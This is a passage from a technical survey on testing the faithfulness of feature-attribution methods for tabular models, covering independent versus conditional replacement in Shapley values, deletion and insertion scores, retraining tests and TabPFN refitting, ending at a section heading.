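Deleting $x_1$ first therefore gives the scores 2, 0, 0 under independent replacement and 2, 1.8, 0 under conditional replacement, where the only column the model uses hardly seems to matter. The area under the curve is 0.5 in the independent test and 1.4 in the conditional one. Deleting $x_2$ first, which is the wrong order, gives 1.5 in both. The correct order still scores better, but the difference shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. These are averages, and a single conditional draw varies around 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the output would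 rise about one time in three when the tester deletes $x_1$.

Restoring columns causes a different error. If both are missing and the tester restores $x_2$, the conditional average rises from 0 to 1.8, although the model ignores $x_2$. Shapley values average over both orders, so they pick up this effect:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - 0) + (2 - 1.8)\big] = 1.1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.8 - 0) + (2 - 2)\big] = 0.9$$

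With independent replacement, the Shapley values are 2 and 0.

The choice between independent and conditional replacement can also reverse the result of a test. Suppose the tester computes infidelity by replacing one column at a time. Under independent replacement, the attribution (2, 0) has an error of 0 and (1.1, 0.9) has an error of 0.81. Under conditional replacement, the errors are 1.62 and 0.81, so the attribution that credits the unused column has the lower error.

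### Treating the model's inputs as causes

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement by treating the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. They separate an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income column. In the world, someone with a higher income would have a lower ratio of debt payments to income. At the keyboard, a tester can change one number and leave the others as they are. Causal inference writes such an intervention with the operator *do*, and for a model's inputs it gives

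$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right side of the formula is independent replacement. The tester doesn't need to know how income and debt affect each other in the world, because only the causal link from the inputs to the output matters. Under the formula, the tester also draws values for all the removed columns together. If income and payments are both removed, their replacements can come from the same other applicant, so they fit each other even if they don't fit the ratio.

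In Janzing and colleagues' main example, an extreme version of the two-column case, two 0/1 columns are always equal and the model returns the first. Under conditional replacement, the second column's Shapley value is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, the same as the first column's. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and approximated them by treating the columns as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right definition, so it is a mistake to try to improve it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

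They also ran experiments with linear models, defining the true attribution of column $j$ as its coefficient times the value's distance from the column mean, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. In one, they picked four of 561 columns of smartphone sensor data at random, trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Independent replacement came closer to the true attributions. This is weak evidence because a linear model's independent Shapley value equals this definition of the true attribution by construction. A linear model also applies the same formula to impossible rows as to real ones, so these experiments could not reveal the main drawback of independent replacement.

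### Predictions where there is no data

Replacing a column's values independently of the other columns can make the model extrapolate. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; not the Hooker who introduced ROAR) gives the example of a model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, though the training data contains no pregnant men. The paper criticizes permutation importance, which shuffles one column over the whole table and records how much the model's error grows. This is a form of independent replacement, but it measures a column's importance to the model overall and not to one prediction.

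They demonstrate the problem with a random forest trained on 200 points. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and a second column, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ but no effect on the outcome. Near the training points, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. Hardly any points had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, so in that region each tree predicted an average of outcomes from one end of the data or the other, and the forest's prediction varied with both columns. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many rows into sparse regions like this one, which made $x_2$ look important.

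In a larger simulation, the outcome depended on ten columns with known coefficients. The first five all had a coefficient of 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be correlated. When all the columns were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three columns with a coefficient of 1, and often above a column with a coefficient of 1.2. The order stayed correct for linear models. Correlation therefore caused errors only when the model was flexible.

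The forest's output does change with $x_2$ in the empty regions, so the test arguably describes the forest correctly, but these changes may have nothing to do with how the model treats real cases. For example, suppose a model returns $x_1$ when the two columns differ by less than 2, and 10 otherwise. With a correlation of 0.9, the columns differ by that much in fewer than one real row in 100,000, so the model almost always returns $x_1$. For the row (2, 2), about half of the independent draws for $x_2$ are below 0, and each of these changes the output to 10. Deleting $x_2$ therefore raises the average output from 2 to 6, while deleting $x_1$ raises it only to 5.4. The test ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ affects almost no real predictions. The same problem occurs with images when a black patch causes a network to classify the image as a crossword puzzle.

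Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a column's replacement values conditionally on the other columns, or training a new model without that column. Both methods make correlated columns look less important than their coefficients suggest. For a linear model, they show that independent shuffling makes a column's importance proportional to its variance, while conditional shuffling counts only the variance that the other columns cannot predict. In the two-column example, $x_1$ has only 19% of the importance under conditional shuffling that it has under independent shuffling.

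They also compared the methods on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled the temperature column and trained a new forest. The new forest can probably use other columns instead, such as the time of year, so the low ranking doesn't show that the original forest didn't use temperature. Redundant pixels cause the same problem under ROAR.

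### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the strongest case for conditional replacement in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that independent replacement is not a controlled study of a model, because it runs the model on inputs it was not trained to handle.

Frye and colleagues tested this with 10,000 synthetic rows of 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, all the columns were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five columns were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, identified every outlier. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five columns had the five largest Shapley values. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds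 at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional replacement.

This happens because independent replacement can combine half of a row of 0s with half of a row of 1s, which produces an outlier, and outliers are what the model is meant to detect. But Frye and colleagues based the correct answer on how they generated the rows, not on the columns on which the forest split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that independent replacement gives poor explanations of why a row is unusual, but weaker evidence about which method better describes the forest.

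*Explaining by Removing* (2020) also gives a theoretical argument for respecting correlations. If a model is treated as an estimate of probabilities, conditional averaging is the only way to predict from some of the features that agrees with both the full model and the distribution of the data under the rules of probability. The paper acknowledges that features the model doesn't use may appear important under this approach, and that users interested in the model's mechanism may prefer an interventional one.

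The conflict with internal fidelity is clearest when two models agree on all real data. Suppose one lender's model checks whether the payment-to-income ratio column exceeds 0.4, and another divides the payments column by the income column and checks whether the result exceeds 0.4. They give the same output for every possible applicant. Independent replacement shows that the first model depends on the ratio column and the second on the payments and income columns. Conditional replacement only produces rows that a real applicant could have, so it must give both models the same explanation.

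Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to respond less to the sex column. The two versions' predictions matched on 98.5% of the data. With independent replacement, the importance of sex dropped to zero in the adjusted network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations of both versions. Someone looking for discrimination would want to know that the predictions had barely changed. Researchers have also shown that explanations relying on unrealistic rows can be manipulated.

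Still, internal fidelity requires an explanation to show which columns a model uses, and an explanation that must be the same for both lenders' models can't do that.

Conditional replacement is closely related to retraining. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from ten yes/no columns whether people had used LSD. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for every subset of the columns, and calculated how much accuracy each column added on average. These averages matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. *Explaining by Removing* proves that the two approaches give the same results when every model is as accurate as its columns allow. Conditional replacement therefore shares the main weakness of ROAR as a test of internal fidelity.

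### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither policy is right in general. They used a logistic regression to predict which LendingClub borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the column mean in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. This is in effect a deletion test. The log odds fell much further when the columns were ranked by independent Shapley values than by conditional ones.

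The result was nearly certain in advance, because setting a column of a linear model to its mean changes the log odds by exactly that column's independent Shapley value. No other ranking could lower the log odds faster. The experiment does show why an applicant would want this ranking, since changing a column that the model doesn't use can't improve a decision, however strongly that column correlates with the ones it does use.

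For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to pick a few columns from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further study would prefer this ranking even though it describes the lasso less accurately. They got similar results more easily by fitting a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes and explaining it with independent Shapley values. Fitting that regression took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

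They also show that conditional replacement can credit a column that is not an input to the model. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it correlates with the model's inputs.

The same distinction matters when reading benchmark scores. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generated tables from known distributions so that they could calculate conditional replacements exactly. On a neural network trained on columns with a correlation of 0.5, SHAPR, which estimates conditional Shapley values, scored 0.80 on their conditional version of the faithfulness estimate, compared with 0.65 for SHAP and 0.52 for LIME. SHAPR may have scored higher partly because it removes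 columns in the same way as the test. On a decision tree for simulated wine data, SHAP and SHAPR both scored 0.53. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend independent replacement for explaining why a model refused a loan.

### What a test of internal fidelity needs

A test of internal fidelity checks whether this particular model used a column, so the tester has to stop the other columns from substituting for it. Independent replacement is the better match for this test because, unlike conditional replacement, it prevents that substitution.

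Independent replacement can still give unreliable results. In the two-column example, a row with $x_2 = 2$ will usually have an $x_1$ close to 1.8, and the average independent replacement of 0 is about four standard deviations below that. This does no harm if the model is linear. If it is a forest or a neural network, the output may change only because the row is so unusual, which is the same confound as with images.

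Training the model on rows with random gaps, as Brocki and Chung did with images, would reduce extrapolation when columns are missing. But *Explaining by Removing* proves that a model trained this way, if it learns perfectly, returns the conditional average whenever a column is missing. It learns to estimate $x_1$ from $x_2$, which brings back the problem with conditional replacement values.

Running the test with both independent and correlated replacement values is informative for some columns. If replacing a column changes the output under neither policy, there is little sign that the model relied on that column for that row. If only independent replacement changes the output, either the model used the column but the other columns predict its value so well that correlated replacement barely changes it, or independent replacement created impossible rows that changed the output. The first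 explanation is correct for $x_1$ in the model $f = x_1$ when the correlation is close to 1, and the second is correct for $x_2$ in the model that returns 10 when the columns differ too much.

Removing strongly correlated columns together is more dependable. In the two-column example, removing both columns gives 0 under either policy. To check for importance that correlated columns share, the most reliable method Hooker and Mentch know is to remove or shuffle pairs of columns and then retrain the model. However, the result applies to the whole group, so it can't show which of its columns the model used.

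### Drawing values that fit the row

Conditional replacement is also hard because the true conditional distribution of a real table is unknown. With only a few yes/no columns, the tester can look for other rows that match the kept columns exactly, as Frye and colleagues did with the drug data. Exact matches may not exist when columns are continuous, so *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) draws the missing values from the most similar rows. Other methods assume that the columns follow a normal distribution, or train a model to generate the missing values.

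Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three alternatives to plain shuffling, including a conditional measure of how much a model relies on a column and a version of knockoffs, which are artificial columns that imitate the correlations of the real ones. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. This addresses the objection by Hooker and Mentch, but avoiding unrealistic rows does not by itself show which of two correlated columns a model uses.

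In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid drawing values by using TabPFN, a network trained in advance on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. They give it the kept columns and have it predict the output of the model being explained, which estimates the conditional average directly. In a simulation with eight normally distributed columns, they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values and compare each method's estimates with them. Methods that assumed a normal distribution had an advantage there, but across all the experiments TabPFN was usually the most accurate. When it wasn't, it was only slightly less accurate and took a fraction of the running time. This accuracy is not evidence of internal fidelity. For the model $f = x_1$ and the row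 (2, 2), an exact method would return 1.1 and 0.9, giving the second column credit even though the model ignores it.

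## Deletion, insertion and retraining tests for regression on tables

In a deletion test of a regression model, large effects can cancel. In the earlier house example, replacing the floor area and then the location moved the predicted price from 300,000 to 250,000 and then to 310,000. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, address this by comparing two rows and tracking the sign of each change.

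### The area between a curve and a straight line

The tester chooses a reference row $x'$ to compare with $x$, the row to explain. The reference row can be another real case, such as a second house, so no column needs a value that means "absent". An explanation method then estimates how much each column contributes to the difference between the two predictions. The insertion test has four steps:

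1. Rank the columns, from the one that should raise the prediction most to the one that should lower it most.
2. Switch the columns of $x$ to their values in $x'$ in that order, one at a time, and record the prediction after each switch.
3. Draw a straight line from the first prediction, $f(x)$, to the last, $f(x')$.
4. Add up the gaps between the recorded predictions and the line, counting gaps below the line as negative.

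A good ranking raises the prediction early, so the curve runs above the line and the score is high. In the deletion test, the tester switches the columns in the opposite order and counts gaps below the line as positive. Hama and colleagues call the score the area between the curves (ABC). With $n$ columns, and $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ for the row after $j$ switches, the insertion score is

$$\text{ABC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f\big(\tilde{x}^{(j)}\big) - \frac{n+1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(x')\big)$$

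For the house, the insertion test switches the location first. If the two effects add up, the predictions are 300,000, 360,000 and 310,000. The line passes through 305,000 in the middle, so the score is 55,000. The deletion test switches the floor area first, giving 300,000, 250,000 and 310,000. The score is again 55,000, so the two effects no longer cancel.

Subtracting the line doesn't change which ranking scores best for a given pair of rows, because the line is the same for every ranking. The subtraction matters when the tester averages over many pairs. Without it, expensive houses would have large areas under the curve whatever the ranking.

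### How interactions enter the score

In an additive model, each column makes its own separate contribution, so switching a column has the same effect whichever others the tester has already switched. If $\Delta_p$ is the effect of the column in place $p$, then

$$\text{ABC} = \sum_{p=1}^{n} \left(\frac{n+1}{2} - p\right) \Delta_p$$

With three columns, the weights are 1, 0 and −1, so the best ranking starts with the columns that increase the prediction most. In an additive model, each column's Shapley value equals its effect on the prediction, so ranking by Shapley values gets the best possible score. The insertion and deletion scores are equal, and a random order scores zero on average.

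Most models also have interactions. The interaction between columns 1 and 2 is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(\text{both switched}) - f(\text{only 1}) - f(\text{only 2}) + f(\text{neither})$$

An interaction has no influence on the curve until the tester has switched all its members, and then it enters in full. For a set of columns $u$, let $\text{last}(u)$ be the place of the member that the tester switches last. The general formula is

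$$\text{ABC} = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \left(\frac{n+1}{2} - \text{last}(u)\right) \Delta_u$$

To score well, a ranking should therefore complete the positive interactions early and leave at least one member of each negative interaction until late.

### A correct ranking that loses

Hama and colleagues construct a three-column example in which ranking by Shapley value isn't best. Two flats are identical except that the second has a pool, a gym and a parking space. A pool alone raises the predicted price by 3 million rupees, a gym by 2 million and parking by 1 million. A pool and a gym together add only 3.5 million instead of 5 million, so their interaction is −1.5 million. The Shapley values split this interaction equally between the pool and the gym, so the pool gets 2.25 million, the gym 1.25 million and parking 1 million.

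The table shows the predictions, in millions of rupees above the price of the first flat.

| Order of switching | Predictions | Sum | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, gym, parking (the Shapley order) | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Pool, parking, gym | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley ranking scores worse even though the Shapley values are exact. Once the flat has a pool, adding a gym raises the price by only 0.5 million, less than adding parking. The gym's Shapley value averages its effect over all orders, but the curve records its effect at only one point. With these separate effects, the Shapley ranking scores worse than the other order whenever the interaction is between −2 and −1, though this can never happen with only two columns.

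Interactions also change the average score of a random ranking. Over all six orders of the three columns, the average ABC is 1 for insertion and −1 for deletion, instead of zero. Hama and colleagues prove that the two averages always sum to zero, and suggest adding the insertion and deletion scores.

In this case, the sum also restores the Shapley ranking to first place. Its deletion score is 0.5, for a total of 2.5, while the rival's deletion score is −0.5, for a total of 2. This is not a coincidence. If columns interact only in pairs, the formulas for the two scores combine into

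$$\text{ABC}_{\text{insertion}} + \text{ABC}_{\text{deletion}} = \sum_{p=1}^{n} (n + 1 - 2p)\, \phi_p$$

where $\phi_p$ is the Shapley value of the column in place $p$ of the insertion order. The Shapley ranking then always has the highest total, although interactions among three or more columns can still upset it. The insertion score alone is also safe for some models with interactions. In logistic regression, for example, the probability is an increasing function of an additive score, and the Shapley ranking gets the best insertion score even when the curve records probabilities.

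### House prices and electron collisions

Hama and colleagues tested six explanation methods on two neural networks. One predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 columns, 36 of them yes/no. They explained its predictions for 391 homes that were not in its training data. For each home, they found the 20 most similar homes that differed from it in at least 12 columns, then chose as the reference the one whose predicted price differed most from that home's.

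The other network used data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on collisions that produced two electrons. It used 16 columns, such as each electron's energy, momentum and charge, to predict the pair's invariant mass, which lay between 2 and 110 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Explanations were computed for 2,000 predictions, and the reference rows were chosen in a similar way, except that all 16 columns had to differ.

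Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for many subsets of columns. DeepLIFT and the related DeepLIFT SHAP rely on a reference input. Higher scores in the table are better, and the units are 10 million rupees for the houses and GeV for the collisions.

| Ranking of the columns | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
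|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Kernel SHAP came first or practically tied for first in every column, but integrated gradients was close behind. On insertion for the houses, the average difference between them was 0.057 (standard error 0.007), and on deletion there was no real difference. Integrated gradients is also much faster, since its running time grows in proportion to the number of columns, while the time needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each added column. The good result for integrated gradients on the houses is a little surprising, because its path runs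 through values that no home in the data has, such as half a swimming pool.

The test's design partly explains the large gap between the top four methods and the two below them, gradient × input and the plain gradient. The top four used the reference row as their baseline, but the other two did not. The plain gradient shows whether increasing a column's value would raise the price, but not whether switching to the reference row increases or decreases that value. It can therefore get the sign of a column's effect wrong even if the gradient is correct.

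Many of the rows along the way are also impossible. In the collision data, only eight of the 16 columns are independent, and the others follow from them. For example, an electron's transverse momentum $p_t$ satisfies

$$p_t^2 = p_x^2 + p_y^2$$

If the tester switches $p_x$ but not yet $p_t$, the equation no longer holds. The loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio has the same problem, but here it affects nearly every row between the two real ones.

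### What changes with the reference row

Hama and colleagues tried two more policies, their term for rules for choosing reference rows, on the collision data. The first paired the collisions at random. The second used the column averages as the reference row for every collision. This row is physically impossible because it gives each electron a charge near zero. The last column of the table shows the correlation between Kernel SHAP's insertion and deletion scores over the 2,000 collisions.

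| Reference row | Kernel SHAP, insertion | Kernel SHAP, deletion | Random order, insertion | Random order, deletion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar collision with a very different prediction | 18.5 | 16.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.820 |
| Random collision | 30.4 | 11.8 | 3.8 | −3.8 | −0.276 |
| Average of every column | 23.5 | 7.6 | 4.2 | −4.3 | 0.587 |

When the references were similar collisions, explanations that did well on insertion usually did well on deletion too, but with random references they tended to do slightly worse on deletion. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.799 for similar references and −0.297 for random ones. If the network were additive, the two scores would be identical for every collision and the correlation would be 1. The drop in correlation therefore comes from interactions, which probably matter more when a collision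 and its reference are far apart.

The gap between insertion and deletion has a simpler cause. Invariant mass can't be negative, and the network never predicted a negative value, so the curve can't fall far below the line. It can rise much further above it, because a few collisions have very high masses, so even a random order scored 3.8 on insertion with random references. A tester who took zero as the score of an uninformative ranking would overrate every method.

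The policy can also change which method scores better. LIME scored far higher than gradient × input when the references were similar collisions, but lower when the reference was the average row (11.9 against 21.6 on insertion). The network's inputs were measured in standard deviations from the mean, so multiplying by the input is the same as multiplying by the distance from the average row. Gradient × input therefore in effect uses the same reference row as the test under the average-row policy.

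One random pair of collisions had an insertion score of over 150 GeV, about five times the average, and a deletion score near zero. The score adds up the gaps at 15 intermediate steps, so it can exceed 110 GeV even if no single prediction does. But the curve for this pair shows that the network responded wildly to some of the artificial rows between the two real ones. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both correctly identified the columns responsible, so they got high insertion scores. Their explanations are faithful to the network's behaviour on those artificial rows, but may reveal little about how it handles real collisions.

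Similar reference rows reduce this danger, which is one reason Hama and colleagues chose them for the houses. However, their policy picks the neighbour with the most different prediction, so it selects the pairs to which the network responds most strongly, and the average score may not be typical. They conclude that a good policy depends on the purpose of the study. If the purpose is to explain why one home costs more than a similar one nearby, the similar home is the obvious reference. Using a random home would make the question vaguer and create stranger rows during the test.

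### Deletion tests on weather forecasts

*GNN-VIEW*, the tool for explaining weather models, adapted the deletion test to regression differently in October 2026. Its network predicts the weather from the state of the atmosphere 6 and 12 hours earlier. The input has about 4.8 million values in 166 fields, each holding one variable, such as temperature at a certain altitude, at one of the two times. The test replaced values with their training mean and recorded the absolute change in the prediction, in standard deviations of the predicted variable.

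They deleted single values in one test and whole fields in another, in order of importance according to integrated gradients. For comparison, they also deleted them in random order and in order of the size of the inputs, which checks whether an explanation merely picks out large numbers. In a third test, they used a version of the faithfulness estimate that removed one field at a time. They ran all three tests on 50 random predictions, on the 50 predictions with the largest errors (with a cap on how many could concern the same kind of variable), and on forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020.

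Integrated gradients did well. Its ranking of the hurricane's fields partly overlapped with the ranking by size, but its attributions predicted the effect of removing a field better than size did. The results were stronger for the two sets of 50 predictions. Gradient × input, which is faster, also did well.

The one value they never deleted was the predicted variable's own value at the same place six hours earlier. The network copies this value directly to its output, so any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. Excluding it from the test makes the test harder to pass, but the test then can't check how much credit an explanation should give to what may be the most important input.

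Effects can still cancel when the tester records absolute changes. In the house example, also replacing the location would shrink the change from 50,000 to 10,000. The area between the curves avoids this by grouping increases and decreases separately. The weather test also uses the same replacement value as the explanation method, since the baseline for integrated gradients was the long-term average of each field. As with the top four methods on the house prices, this probably helps the score.

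### Retraining gives nearly straight lines

Hama and colleagues also ran ROAR, the retraining test, on both datasets to compare Kernel SHAP with integrated gradients. They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100% of the columns with the mean for continuous columns and the most common value for the others. They then trained a new network and measured its error on unseen rows, repeating the whole procedure five times. With a good ranking, the error should rise steeply at first.

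Instead, the error rose in a nearly straight line from the full set of columns to none, so the highest-ranked columns seemed to matter about as much as the lowest-ranked ones. As a control, the researchers also ranked the columns by signed attribution. Ranking by absolute value should have been clearly better, because prediction error doesn't depend on whether a column raises or lowers the prediction. The signed ranking did almost as well.

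They offer two explanations. Perhaps neither method can identify the columns that matter for accuracy, or perhaps most columns can be replaced by some combination of the others, so removing a few does little harm. The second explanation fits the collision data well, where half of the columns can be derived from the rest. It also fits Song and colleagues' warning that ROAR curves partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the model or the explanation.

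The insertion and deletion scores are some evidence against the first explanation, since both methods were far better than chance at finding the columns that moved the original network's predictions. They don't rule it out, because a column can move individual predictions a lot without adding much to accuracy. A random order would have helped interpret the straight lines, but the only control was the signed ranking.

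The replacement values may also have affected the results. If the removed columns differed from case to case, as in the original ROAR, their positions could have revealed the target. This leak would be worse for the collisions, because a new network can easily detect a momentum exactly equal to the column mean, while a yes/no column set to its most common value looks normal.

*AGOP-IxG*, which used ROAR on census and credit-card data, avoids this leak. It averages the attributions over all training rows to get a single ranking, then replaces the same 5 to 50% of columns in every row. Each replaced column has the same value in every row, so it contains no information. However, the test no longer checks explanations of single predictions. An attribution method could rank the columns correctly on average and still be wrong about many individual applicants.

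### Does TabPFN make retraining cheap?

Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for off-distribution inputs, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. Retraining simple models on small tables is already practical. Tabular foundation models, such as the pretrained network TabPFN, could make it practical for large networks too. To fit TabPFN to a new table, the user supplies the training rows along with the rows to predict, and the network processes them together in one pass without changing its weights. To retrain without a column, the tester deletes the column from both sets of rows and runs the network again.

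Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, used this to compute Shapley values by actually refitting the model for each subset of columns. SHAP usually fills in the missing columns instead. For $M$ subsets, $n$ training rows, $m$ rows to explain and $L$ replacement values per subset, the costs grow as

$$\text{refitting: } (n^2 + nm)\,M, \qquad \text{filling in: } n^2 + nmML$$

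If $n$ and $m$ are about equal and the tester uses two or more replacement values, refitting takes no more computation than filling in. In experiments on three tables with six columns each, refitting almost always came closer to the true Shapley values for the same amount of computation. But the true values were defined by refitting, which gave it an advantage.

At that time, TabPFN could handle only about 1,000 training rows. The latest version handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs. The report also ranks TabPFN-3.5 ahead of boosted trees on standard benchmarks, so more people are likely to need explanations of TabPFN itself.

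Refitting a model on a table of ordinary size can now take only seconds. Olsen and Christensen refitted TabPFN-2.5 for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 columns in a census table with 30,000 training rows. On one graphics processor, this took under 11 hours with a single pass per fit, or about 2.4 seconds per subset. With TabPFN's default of averaging eight passes, it took nearly three days, or about 15 seconds per subset. At these speeds, the five refits per attribution method in a test like that in *AGOP-IxG* would take between 12 seconds and a little over a minute.

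Refitting is still slow on very large tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous version, gives about 107 seconds for a single pass with a million training rows. At the default eight passes, one refit would take about 14 minutes and five would take over an hour. TabPFN-3.5 takes up to twice as long on large tables, and beyond 128,000 rows its running time grows with the square of the number of rows.

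The same report describes a much larger saving. Storing the results of processing the training rows and reusing them for every prediction made computing Shapley values more than 120 times faster. A retraining test can't benefit in the same way, because the network must process the training rows again for each new set of columns.

TabPFN accepts missing values, so testers can mark columns as missing in the rows to predict instead of refitting. Olsen and Christensen found this less accurate than refitting on a table of seven measurements of abalones (a kind of shellfish). They used each approach to predict another model's output from subsets of the columns. With the same version of TabPFN, the squared error was 5.96 when they marked columns as missing and 1.14 when they refitted. They suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training tables contained few examples of entirely missing columns.

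A retraining test still measures the same thing when refitting takes little compute. The shapiq documentation page *Explaining TabPFN* describes refitting as "faithful to the model" because it avoids artificial rows. It is faithful in the sense that it shows what TabPFN would predict if it had never had the column. The weights also stay the same, which partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. But the predictions depend on the training rows as well as the weights, and after a refit TabPFN can start relying on a correlated column.

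Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give an example that shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an outcome is the product of two independent columns, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise. A third column, $Q$, has a correlation of $\rho$ with $Z$ but no effect of its own. All three columns have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best possible model uses $Z$ and $W$ and ignores $Q$. If the tester removes $Z$ and refits, the new model uses $Q$ instead, and its squared error rises by only

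$$1 - \rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.19, compared with 1 for removing $W$, although the original model used $Z$ and $W$ equally.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't regard this as an error, because they want to know how much information each column adds about the outcome beyond what the others provide. In their simulations, foundation models generally recovered such quantities as well as boosted trees did, and often better. Fast refitting is therefore useful for deciding, for example, whether a column is worth collecting. To find out whether TabPFN used $Z$ for a given prediction, the tester has to leave the training rows unchanged and change only the value of $Z$ in the row to predict, which again requires a replacement value.

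## Ablation tests for tabular classifiers and their safeguards

An ablation test is a deletion test that scores a classifier on many labelled rows at once. The tester replaces the top-ranked columns in every row and records how far the classifier's accuracy or F1 score falls. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. If the ranking is good, performance should fall after only a few columns are replaced. The test is coarse for any single row, because a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it lets the tester compare the result with the score of a classifier that has learned nothing.

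### Which baselines suit a table

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, used an ablation test to compare baselines for four attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Kernel SHAP. Their five tables had between 11 and 561 columns and covered subjects such as card fraud, spam and criminal records. They tried six baselines:

- a constant, the same for every row
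- a random sample of training rows
- the row itself with Gaussian noise added
- a blurred copy of the row
- random values from each column's range
- the row furthest from the one to explain

Blur mixes neighbouring columns, whose order in a table is arbitrary, so they averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders.

The first four baselines generally did well. The other two were often hardly better than a random ranking, although random values from the full range had worked well on images. No baseline was best everywhere. Haug and colleagues suspect that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the real distribution of the data, since the furthest row may be an outlier and uniform random values may not resemble any real case.

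The experiment can't confirm this, because the test always replaced columns with random noise. A baseline may have scored well because it suits tabular data, or because it produces rankings that suit that kind of noise.

### Separating the baseline from the replacement value

Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, raise this objection and vary the two separately. (They describe the earlier replacement as Gaussian blur, but Haug and colleagues report random noise.) Their procedure works as follows:

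1. Train a classifier, and choose an explanation method, a baseline and a replacement rule.
2. Explain every test row and rank its columns. Alternatively, average the absolute attributions over all rows to get one global ranking.
3. Record the classifier's performance on the unaltered rows.
4. Replace the top-ranked column in each row and record the performance again.
5. Continue down the ranking until every column has a replacement value.

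The researchers used four baselines: the column medians, a sample of training rows, a sample of rows from the opposite class, and the five nearest neighbours. Each sample contained 50 rows, which gave nearly the same global rankings as the full training data. They consider ten rows, the number Haug and colleagues used, to be too few. To ablate a feature, they replaced its value with the column median, a value drawn at random from the column, or the value from the furthest row.

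Hameed and colleagues handle categorical features differently in both the ranking and the replacement. They rank a category by the sum of the attributions of its one-hot columns. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.25, and the columns for clerk and nurse have 0.2 and 0.1. Income would come first if the columns were ranked separately, but occupation as a whole has 0.3 and should rank above it. When they replace a category, they always use a valid value, so the "median" occupation is the most common one and the "furthest" occupation is any other one, picked at random. This avoids rows with two occupations or none, which one-hot columns can otherwise produce, and it made the ablation curves smoother.

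### A floor, a cut-off and a random order

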